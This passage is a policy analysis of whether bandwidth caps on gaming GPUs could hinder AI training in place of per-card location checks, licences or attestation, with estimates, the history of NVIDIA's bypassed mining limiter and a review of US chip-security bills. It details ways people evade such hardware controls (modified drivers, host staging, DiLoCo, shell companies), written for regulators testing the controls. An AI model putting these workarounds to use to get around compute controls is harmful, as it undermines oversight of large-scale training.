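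A few months later, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two connected servers, each with two A100s. Their aim was to let a data centre prove that it was only running models and not training them. Ordinary training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, while answering text questions took about 10 KB/s and generating images took up to 700 KB/s. They concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB/s, a thousandth of the speed in the Bureau's example, would prevent the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

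Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own monitoring with DiLoCo. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the servers still exchanged it in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which were easy to detect. This result is more reassuring for an alarm than for a hard cap. They didn't test Streaming DiLoCo, which spreads the same exchange over time. Their monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, so they describe it as trivial to deceive.

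Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of one gigabit a second for each group of 72 GPUs, or about 1.7 MB/s per GPU. Lucid estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as much computing. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI model, and Lucid hasn't yet built the system.

Much of the estimated penalty comes from other parts of the design. Each group has enough memory to run a current model but at most 1/36 of what it would need to train the larger one. A router also sends each request to a random group, so the operator can't easily pass activations from one chosen group to the next. Cameras, sealed enclosures and inspections would stop the operator from adding hidden connections. A government might be able to require all this of a few hundred data centres, but not of the owners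 of gaming PCs.

### Why a gaming card is harder to cap

The Bureau's example applies the limit to a complete product, including its processors and network adapters, but NVIDIA sells a GeForce card as one part of a computer whose other parts come from many companies. Capping the whole computer's network connection at 1 GB/s would bother few gamers, since that is more than a hundred times the typical home upload speed. But every maker of network adapters would have to cooperate, and the cap would still be too high to stop training over the internet, since Pluralis accepted connections of 200 megabits a second, or 25 MB/s, for its 8.6-billion-parameter run.

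The limit would therefore have to be in the card. NVIDIA could make the present block on P2P permanent by designing a card that never exchanges data directly with another. Even if that block were perfect, cards could exchange data through the computer's main memory. Eight RTX 5090s already reach a bus bandwidth of 14.75 GB/s with this method, called host staging. Once a card has copied its gradients into main memory, any program on the computer can forward them to another card or a network.

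O'Gara and colleagues discuss this kind of relay as a way round limits on data-centre chips. It greatly slows communication between those chips, because PCIe is much slower than NVLink, but GeForce cards normally communicate this way.

Encryption would not solve the problem, because games, video editors and scientific programs run partly on the main processor and need to read the card's results. Any program that can read the results can also pass them on, and a card that kept them encrypted would be useless for much of its ordinary work.

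O'Gara and colleagues suggest that longer PCIe delays might discourage relaying. On a gaming card, such delays would slow games but do little to hinder data parallelism, which builders of consumer clusters already prefer. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame, so waiting an extra millisecond just once per frame would use up 6 per cent of that time. The same delay would badly slow tensor parallelism. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, 128 all-reduces would add at least 0.13 seconds to 0.10 seconds of computing. But a data-parallel run that exchanges gradients every 40 seconds would barely change.

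### How low the cap would have to be

Training runs at half speed when communication takes as long as computing, assuming the two don't overlap. Setting the earlier formulas for these times equal, with two bytes for each gradient, gives

*B* = (2/3) × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *F*/*D*

where *B* is the bandwidth each card gets in each direction, *N* the number of cards, *F* the operations each card achieves per second and *D* the tokens it processes per step. The size of the model cancels out.

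The table applies this to a two-billion-parameter model trained on RTX 5090s. It uses the speed and batch size from the first phase of the Puro-2B run, which were 238 trillion operations a second per card and about 6.3 million tokens per step. It assumes every card holds a full copy of the model.

| Cards | Tokens per card per step | Bandwidth at which training runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 786,432 | 0.18 GB/s |
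| 24 | 262,144 | 0.58 GB/s |
| 96 | 65,536 | 2.4 GB/s |
| 1,536 | 4,096 | 39 GB/s |

Even the link speed that NVIDIA's standard driver allows within a server is too low to keep training on 1,536 cards above half speed. To hold training on eight cards below half speed, the cap would have to be about 1/80 of that link speed.

Games need far more than 0.18 GB/s, and the range of cards on sale gives a rough idea of how much. NVIDIA's mid-range RTX 4060 has only eight Gen 4 lanes, or 16 GB/s each way, and runs games well. AMD's cheaper RX 6500 XT has four lanes, which carry 4 GB/s in an older Gen 3 slot. Reviewers found that many games ran noticeably slower there, partly because the card has little memory and must often fetch data. At 0.18 GB/s, filling an RTX 5090's memory would take three minutes, instead of half a second at its slot's full speed.

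A cap of 16 GB/s on all slot traffic would probably slow games only slightly, but it would halve the speed of this training only on clusters of about 630 cards or more. Larger batches would raise that threshold.

Halving training speed is also a weak restriction. One server with eight cards could train Puro-2B in about 102 days, and at half speed it would need about seven months. Making the run a hundred times as long would require a cap of 1.8 MB/s per card, close to the figure in Lucid's design.

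Even this would be too high if the developer used DiLoCo. With 500 steps between exchanges, eight cards would still run at half speed on 0.35 MB/s each. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 MB/s, applied to each card, would lengthen the run by only about 35 per cent, ignoring any loss of quality.

A cap of 1 MB/s would be much more effective against models that don't fit on one card. If an 8-billion-parameter model were split into a pipeline across eight cards, each card would spend about 0.1 seconds computing on a 4,096-token sequence and 34 seconds sending the activations. Pluralis's method of shrinking activations 100-fold would cut the transfer to 0.34 seconds, still more than three times the computing time. The cap would largely confine developers to models of about two billion parameters, but no game could run on a card with a slot that slow.

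### Capping only what leaves the card

The Bureau's wording about one direction suggests a better option for gaming cards. Most of a game's slot traffic goes into the card, as textures, shapes and drawing commands, and the finished picture usually leaves through the display cable. But training requires every card to send about as much as it receives. A manufacturer could therefore leave incoming traffic fast and cap only the speed at which a card sends data out through its slot.

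Some gaming setups would still need a fairly high cap. In many laptops, the graphics card sends its pictures to the screen through the main processor's graphics circuits, which takes about 2 GB/s at 4K and 60 frames a second. A cap at this level would halve the speed of Puro-2B-style training on about 80 cards, but would make it only 9 per cent slower on eight.

Desktop cards might tolerate a much lower cap, perhaps even the 0.18 GB/s that would halve the speed of eight cards. None of the published designs addresses this, and it would need testing with real games. Video editors, 3D artists and scientists would notice such a low cap immediately, because they often copy large results back into main memory. So would people training a model on a single card with software such as RoundPipe, which sends activations and gradients to main memory.

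DiLoCo limits this option too, because a cap would have to be as low as 0.35 MB/s to halve the speed of an eight-card DiLoCo run. At that rate, saving an uncompressed 4K screenshot would take about a minute and a half. A one-way cap could probably make ordinary training on dozens or hundreds of gaming cards inefficient while remaining tolerable for most players, but it could not stop small groups of cards from training small models.

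### Where to enforce the cap

A manufacturer could enforce a cap in the driver, the firmware, the chip's fuses or the chip's design. The driver is software that runs on the computer, and firmware is software that runs on the card. A card can refuse firmware that doesn't carry the manufacturer's digital signature. Fuses are tiny parts of a chip that the manufacturer can set permanently at the factory, for example to disable some circuits. The manufacturer can also design the chip without those circuits. The table ranks these options from weakest to strongest.

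| Place | Cost to the manufacturer | Can the manufacturer lift the cap later? | Resistance to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | very low | yes, with an update | low; one modified driver can work on many cards |
| Signed firmware | low | yes, with a signed update | moderate; depends on the signing keys and on the manufacturer making no mistakes |
| Fuses | low if the chip already has the necessary circuits | usually not | high; an attacker would have to alter each chip |
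| Missing circuits | a separate chip design, unless all versions leave them out | no | highest; there is nothing to switch back on |

Unlike the other caps, a driver cap can reach cards that people already own. But owners can keep an old driver or install a modified one, as some did to restore P2P on the RTX 4090. Keeping the code secret didn't stop people from bypassing NVIDIA's block on GPUDirect RDMA.

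Signed firmware is a reasonable compromise for a cap that a regulator might want to change. If the signature check works, owners can't simply edit the firmware. But the manufacturer must protect its signing keys and make the card reject older versions found to have flaws.

Fuses and missing circuits are much harder to defeat, but they suit some limits better than others. Removing NVLink worked because no game needed it. NVIDIA could also remove the hardware that P2P depends on, although the large memory window that the 2024 patch uses also speeds up games. NVIDIA can't remove the slot, but a fuse could turn off some of its lanes. The remaining speed would have to be high enough for games, which is far too high to slow a small training run. Capping one direction more severely would require a new circuit on the chip that counts outgoing data and delays it.

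Regulators may also want to adjust a cap as cards and training methods improve. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which proposes a secure processor for enforcing rules on AI chips, says that no one should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. A cap made by leaving circuits off the card meets only the first requirement, while a cap set in the driver meets only the second. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that could enforce changeable rules. On a gaming card, though, such a mechanism would itself be a governance feature, so the cap would no longer avoid the need to put one on every card.

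New hardware would also take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. A new link-limiting circuit might be simpler, but the tens of millions of graphics boards sold each year before its introduction would remain uncapped.

### The precedent of the mining limiter

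NVIDIA has already tried to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2021, when miners were buying large numbers of cards, it announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half the normal speed. The limiter slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, but games still ran at full speed. NVIDIA also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

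The limiter was stronger than an ordinary driver restriction. NVIDIA said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it. But within a month, the company accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

In May 2021, NVIDIA announced the limiter for newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. By August, mining programs could recover about 70 per cent of the limited cards' normal mining speed, and by May 2022 some could recover nearly all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and NVIDIA removed the limiter from its drivers the next month. The limiter had lasted about 20 months but worked largely as intended for no more than six.

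The secure exchange didn't protect the limiter from NVIDIA's own mistake, and it couldn't ensure that the card would recognise mining when a program disguised it. Miners had a strong incentive to find workarounds because faster cards earned them more money. Once one programmer had found a method, thousands of others could use it. A developer who wanted to train a model on capped cards would also need only one such method.

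A cap that slowed a card's links only during AI training would avoid the conflict with games, but the card would have to detect training. This is harder than detecting Ethereum mining, which used one known algorithm. Training takes many forms, and its main operation, matrix multiplication, is also used by the AI features that sharpen images and generate extra frames in games. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that no one has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Mistakes would also affect many people who weren't training AI. If the cap wrongly slowed one card in a hundred, it would affect about 450,000 of the graphics boards shipped in 2025.

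## Could a link cap replace governance features on each card?

A link cap limits what cards can do together, so it could replace per-card governance features only where the danger comes from many cards working together, and even there it would have to be strict. The main US bills on chip security don't cover gaming cards, so for now a cap on those cards would add a restriction rather than replace a per-card requirement.

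### How the per-card features work

Location verification relies on the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that this can confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact position or what it is doing. Delay only makes a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler can't use it to fake a nearby location. But someone who extracted the key could fake one by answering from a computer close to the server.

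The method suits data centres better than homes. Seoul is less than 500 km from the Chinese coast, so a card there would have to answer a local server within about three milliseconds to prove that it wasn't in China. Many home connections take longer than that just to reach the internet provider.

Expiring licences, which CNAS calls offline licensing, go further because they can stop a chip. The issuer signs a licence that lets one chip perform a set number of operations. The chip counts them and slows down or turns off when it reaches the limit. At the speed of the first phase of the Puro-2B run, an allowance of 10^21 operations would give an RTX 5090 about seven weeks of training. But the same allowance would last about 18 years if the card constantly ran an 8-billion-parameter model for one user, because that work depends mainly on memory speed and needs little arithmetic. An expiry date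 would limit this use as well, but then every gamer would also have to renew their licence.

Workload attestation is a signed report on what a chip is running. The chip calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and an outside party compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. The approved software can also record how much computing a job used. This software has to run in a protected part of the system, called a trusted execution environment, so that the owner can't alter the record. Attestation doesn't stop anything by itself, so someone has to demand the reports and act when they are missing.

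All these features depend on secrets inside the chip. CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design the protections for such secrets to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and the owner of a gaming card always has that access.

### Five cases compared

The table compares the features with the one-way cap described earlier, set at 2 GB/s (the level for gaming laptops) and at 0.18 GB/s (a possible but untested level for desktop cards).

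| Case | Location check | Expiring licence | Workload attestation | Link cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled card running a small model | card can't prove it is in a permitted country | stops the card, perhaps only after years | reports the model | no effect |
| Eight-card server training a small model | shows the region | limits total computing | reports the training | 9% slower at 2 GB/s; half speed at 0.18 GB/s |
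| Cluster of thousands of cards | shows the region | limits total computing | reports the training | 5% slower at 2 GB/s; six to seven times slower at 0.18 GB/s |
| Training over the internet | shows each card's region | limits each card's share | reports each card's share | almost no effect |
| Cards already sold | weak, by software update only | weak, by software update only | weak, by software update only | weak, by software update only |

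A link cap would not stop smuggled cards from each running a small model. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. Location checks could have revealed the move, while slower links would only have made the chips less useful for training.

For a server with eight cards, the most useful feature would be the expiring licence. Training Puro-2B on one server would take about 2.1 × 10^21 operations per card, so the owner would have to renew each card's 10^21-operation licence twice, and the issuer could ask why. A location check would show only that the eight cards were in the same region, so it couldn't distinguish the server from the gaming computers of eight neighbours.

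A cap of 2 GB/s would hardly affect a cluster of thousands of cards, even though this is where a cap should be most effective. The training run of 10^25 operations described earlier uses 6,700 RTX 5090s to train a 49-billion-parameter model. Each step takes about 12.3 seconds, with 9.8 spent computing and 2.5 sending gradients between servers. The eight cards in a server share one network adapter, which leaves each about 2.5 GB/s. Lowering this to 2 GB/s would lengthen the step by only about 5 per cent, provided the software sends activations while the cards compute. The cap would mainly stop the owner from speeding up the cluster by adding more adapters.

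At 0.18 GB/s, the same cards would need 34 seconds per step to send gradients and, if the model is 8,192 numbers wide, another 37 seconds to pass activations along the pipeline. Each step would take about 81 seconds. Developers could recover much of this time by exchanging gradients less often, as in DiLoCo, and by compressing activations, as Pluralis did. Both methods have drawbacks, and nobody has combined them at this scale.

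Licences and attestation would apply more directly to a large cluster, because its owner would need thousands of renewals or have to submit thousands of reports. Both measures would still need reliable records of who owns the cards. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and could split the renewals or reports among several such companies.

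None of the tools works well against training over the internet. Pluralis accepted connections of 25 MB/s, a seventh of the stricter cap. Its 330 machines each performed about 10^20 operations on average, a tenth of the allowance in the licence example. Every contributor could have been in a permitted country. Attestation could in principle reveal that the machines were training the same model, but only if an authority collected reports from every machine and compared those reports across borders.

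None of them can have much effect on cards already sold, because owners can refuse a software update. Data-centre operators usually want updates and support, so an authority has more influence over them than over gamers.

### Arguments for a cap

A cap built into the chip would protect privacy better than any of the alternatives, because it needs no name, address, account or internet connection and creates no record of what people do with their computers. CNAS gives the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip as an example of how badly a government-designed feature can turn out. The chip was supposed to improve security but contained a back door that gave officials access to private data.

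A fixed cap also can't be used to disable cards remotely. If gaming cards needed a licence to run, anyone who took control of the licensing system could disable millions of home computers, and a company failure or a long server outage could do the same by accident. A card with fewer circuits would keep working in all of these cases.

A link cap would also be easier to administer than location checks on each card. At the 2025 rate, the industry sells about 224 million graphics boards in five years. If each of them responded to a check once a day, the servers would handle about 2,600 checks a second, which isn't difficult, but following up the failures would be. If one card in a thousand failed to respond because its owner was on holiday or had sold it, the authority would have 224,000 unexplained cards on any given day.

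Supporters of per-card features can point out that consumers already accept similar technology. Apple's iPhone has a security module that blocks unauthorised software, and many games use a security chip in the PC to detect cheating. So manufacturers can manage secret keys in very large numbers of consumer products. But these systems mostly protect the owner or other players. A gamer gains nothing from reporting a card's location to a government, so has more reason to resist it.

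Finally, a cap mainly targets large-scale training. If the manufacturer set the level well, most people with one gaming card would never notice the cap, whereas a licence or location check would apply to all of them. CNAS makes a related argument for "bandwidth bottlenecking" in data-centre chips, which would prevent untrusted buyers from training advanced models without restricting other heavy computing. It lists this as one of several tools, alongside location verification and licensing. CNAS's version would need some of the key management that a fixed cap avoids, because the exporter can update its limits.

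### Arguments against a cap

A link cap works the same way for every owner in every country, so it would slow a university in Ohio as much as a military laboratory in a country under US sanctions. Export control is mostly about who has a chip and where it is, and a cap provides no information on either.

Defenders of a cap could answer that sellers can check buyers without adding anything to the card. In October, Morales reported that the US retailer Micro Center had begun requiring RTX 5090 buyers to show photo ID and sign a promise not to export the card (*Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, 2026). Buyers give up some privacy, but only once. The check also stops working when the first buyer resells the card.

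A more serious weakness is that a link cap doesn't cover work done on a single card, such as running small models or generating answers for reinforcement learning. A defender can only reply that this work is outside the cap's purpose, and that detecting it would mean monitoring everything people do on their own computers. That's a fair reason to keep per-card governance features off gaming cards, but it means a cap can't replace those features for single-card work.

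A fixed cap also becomes weaker with time. CNAS notes that a given capability takes less and less hardware as chips and algorithms improve, so controls have to widen to achieve the same aim. An issuer can reduce the allowance in the next licence, but nobody can lower a permanent factory-set cap on a card that has already been sold.

Much of the harm from a link cap would fall on small laboratories. A cap strict enough to matter would halve the speed of ordinary training on eight cards, and the obvious alternative is a workstation card. According to GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"*, NVIDIA charged $16,000 for its RTX Pro 6000 in September 2026, when an RTX 5090 cost over $5,000. The workstation card has 96 GB of memory, as much as three RTX 5090s, so the price per gigabyte is similar. But three RTX 5090s together can do arithmetic much faster, and a laboratory can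 buy them one at a time. A government could reduce the harm by subsidising uncapped cards for research or giving universities time on public clusters.

### Who is buying gaming cards for AI?

The case for any restriction on gaming cards depends partly on how many of them people use for AI, and the evidence on this is poor. In September 2026, an X user posted photographs of pallets of RTX 5090s and wrote that many Chinese companies were buying the cards and building them into AI workstations to sell. GamesRadar+ repeated the story and argued that the RTX 5090 was no longer really a gaming card. Three days later, Amir (2026) warned in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* that the photographs might be AI-generated.

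The prices are better evidence of strong demand. The card launched at $1,999, and sellers were now asking $5,000 to $9,000. Few gamers would pay that, but a company that earns money from the card might. Prices also depend on how many cards NVIDIA makes, though, so we can't tell from them what share goes to AI, let alone how many end up in large clusters.

The confirmed cases are much smaller, such as the 96 RTX 5090s in the Puro-2B run. A regulator would need distributors' sales records to check for hidden clusters of several thousand cards, and nobody seems to have published such records.

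Chinese companies have ordered workstation cards in far greater numbers. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reported in October, citing Reuters, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, which comply with US export limits. NVIDIA reportedly told them it had planned to make far fewer and couldn't fill the orders. Though these aren't gaming cards, the orders suggest that large AI companies will buy whatever the rules allow, including products that NVIDIA doesn't design for its biggest clusters.

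### Chip-security bills and gaming cards

As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to passing new chip controls. Existing export rules cover the RTX 5090 because of its arithmetic speed, but they don't require the card to report its location, hold a licence or attest to its work.

The Chip Security Act would require some exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version of it to the House's annual defence bill in June. It lists three kinds of mechanism and lets the Secretary of Commerce accept others:

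- periodic inspections or inventories where the buyer keeps the chips
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips
- location checks using timed messages to a trusted server

The company statements that the text calls "attestations" differ from workload attestation. A company signs them, and they cover possession rather than what the chips are computing.

Huizenga's version excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as well as all chips inside the United States. The first exclusion would exempt GeForce cards everywhere. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require kill switches or other mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, or location checks that need new hardware. Expiring licences and a link cap would both be hard to reconcile with that provision. A cap also couldn't meet the amendment's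 main requirement, because slow links don't show whether someone has smuggled a chip.

The AI Overwatch Act would control sales themselves. The version proposed in June, Mast's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require a licence for any chip that meets at least one of several technical thresholds, including a link speed of 1,100 GB/s or more. The RTX 5090's link speed is far below that, but the card meets the thresholds for arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. It would be exempt only because this bill, too, excludes chips that companies don't design or market for data centres.

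Like the existing export rules, both bills therefore depend on how a manufacturer markets a chip. That test could become weak, because a company can market a card for workstations and still receive orders for it from the largest data-centre operators, as happened with the RTX Pro 5500.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include both acts and a third, the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and that leaders expected to release the text within days. The final wording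 could still change how the bills treat gaming cards.

Even for data-centre chips, the requirements may be mild at first. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. Inspections are only one of several options in that version, and because they would be "periodic", a company could prepare for them. The first requirements could take effect a year after the Act passes, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger ones might take about four years.

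Manufacturers can probably build location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relayed his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so Foster's account is the only evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster was talking about AI chips in data centres, where a permanent fast connection is normal.

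### Cards and computers from other makers

A cap on GeForce cards alone would cover most of the market, but it would give people who want to build clusters a reason to buy from other makers.

AMD's gaming cards would be the easiest substitute for capped NVIDIA cards. In 2013, AMD stopped using bridges between its high-end cards and began sending finished frames directly through the PCIe slots. Its open-source Linux driver also supports P2P for computing between cards that expose all their memory on the bus. The RX 7900 XTX has as much memory as the RTX 4090 (24 GB) and about three-quarters of its speed in the usual 16-bit training format. AMD's main disadvantage has been that developers write most AI software for NVIDIA cards first, and a cap would encourage them to change that.

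Intel has a smaller share but has promoted inexpensive cards for this purpose. In 2025, it presented a workstation design with up to eight Arc Pro B60 cards, each with 24 GB of memory, and its software for running language models on them uses P2P. Intel sells the B60 as a professional card, so a cap that applied only to products labelled "gaming" would not cover it, even though it costs less than many gaming cards.

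Apple's computers have no slot between the GPU and the main processor that a cap could slow down, because both are on the same chip and share memory. Since late 2025, Apple's operating system has let Macs read and write one another's memory over Thunderbolt 5 cables, which carry about 10 GB/s each way. Apple launched its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory, as much as 16 RTX 5090s. Four such machines can hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte per parameter. They are much slower than NVIDIA's best cards at the arithmetic that training needs, so they are better suited to running models than to training them. A regulator could cap the Thunderbolt ports, but people also use those for disks and displays.

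AMD, Intel and Apple are US companies, so one US law could cover them as well as NVIDIA. Chinese companies are harder to reach. Moore Threads has sold gaming cards in China since 2022, and the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2023. Its cards have been much weaker than NVIDIA's, but it has no reason to add a US-designed cap, and a strict cap on imported cards would help it find customers. For data-centre chips, Huizenga's amendment would address this problem by letting the Secretary waive the security requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much and other controls had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips. A law on gaming cards would probably need a similar clause.

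### Combining a cap with other rules

A government could let manufacturers either cap a card's links or build in reporting features. Gamers would mostly buy the capped cards and keep their privacy, while a laboratory that needed fast links would accept location checks to get them. NVIDIA already sells separate gaming and workstation lines, so it could divide its products this way without much reorganisation.

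This offer would attract a manufacturer only if the alternative were a real burden. The current bills already exempt GeForce cards from per-card features without requiring a cap, so NVIDIA would gain nothing by adding one. Congress would have to make the exemption conditional on a cap, or the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to offer something else, such as easier exports. Easier exports would be risky because a capped RTX 5090 with full arithmetic speed would still be excellent for running models. It would be safer to exempt capped cards only from features meant to prevent large-scale training and leave the rules on who may buy them unchanged.

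Before granting an exemption, a regulator would need evidence that the cap slows the training it is meant to slow. A link speed on a data sheet isn't enough, nor is a test on eight cards with standard software. Testers should use at least several hundred cards and try the best workarounds available to a determined group, including infrequent exchanges, compressed activations, modified drivers and relaying through main memory. They should publish how the delay grows with the number of cards. A cap of 2 GB/s would probably fail, since by the estimate above it adds only about 5 per cent to the length of a run on 6,700 cards.

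The regulator would also need evidence that the cap meets Burga's test, under which removing a protection must be costly for every chip. An independent laboratory could check this, as one must already check the link speed of H200s bound for China. The loss to ordinary users is the least studied part of the proposal, and separate tests with games, video editing and scientific software would measure it.

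Any exemption should expire after a year or two unless new tests support it, because training methods change faster than hardware. Cards sold before then would keep their cap, so the regulator should leave a wide margin when first setting it.

Rules for large facilities could cover what a cap misses. The 6,700 cards in the example would draw nearly 4 megawatts before cooling, and someone has to supply that power and house about 840 servers. A duty to register clusters above a certain size would apply to cards already sold, to AMD and Chinese cards, and to capped cards whose owners had bypassed the limit. It would require nothing of a person with one card at home. However, it would miss training spread over the internet, and an owner willing to break the law could split a cluster among several buildings and train across them using the same low-communication methods.
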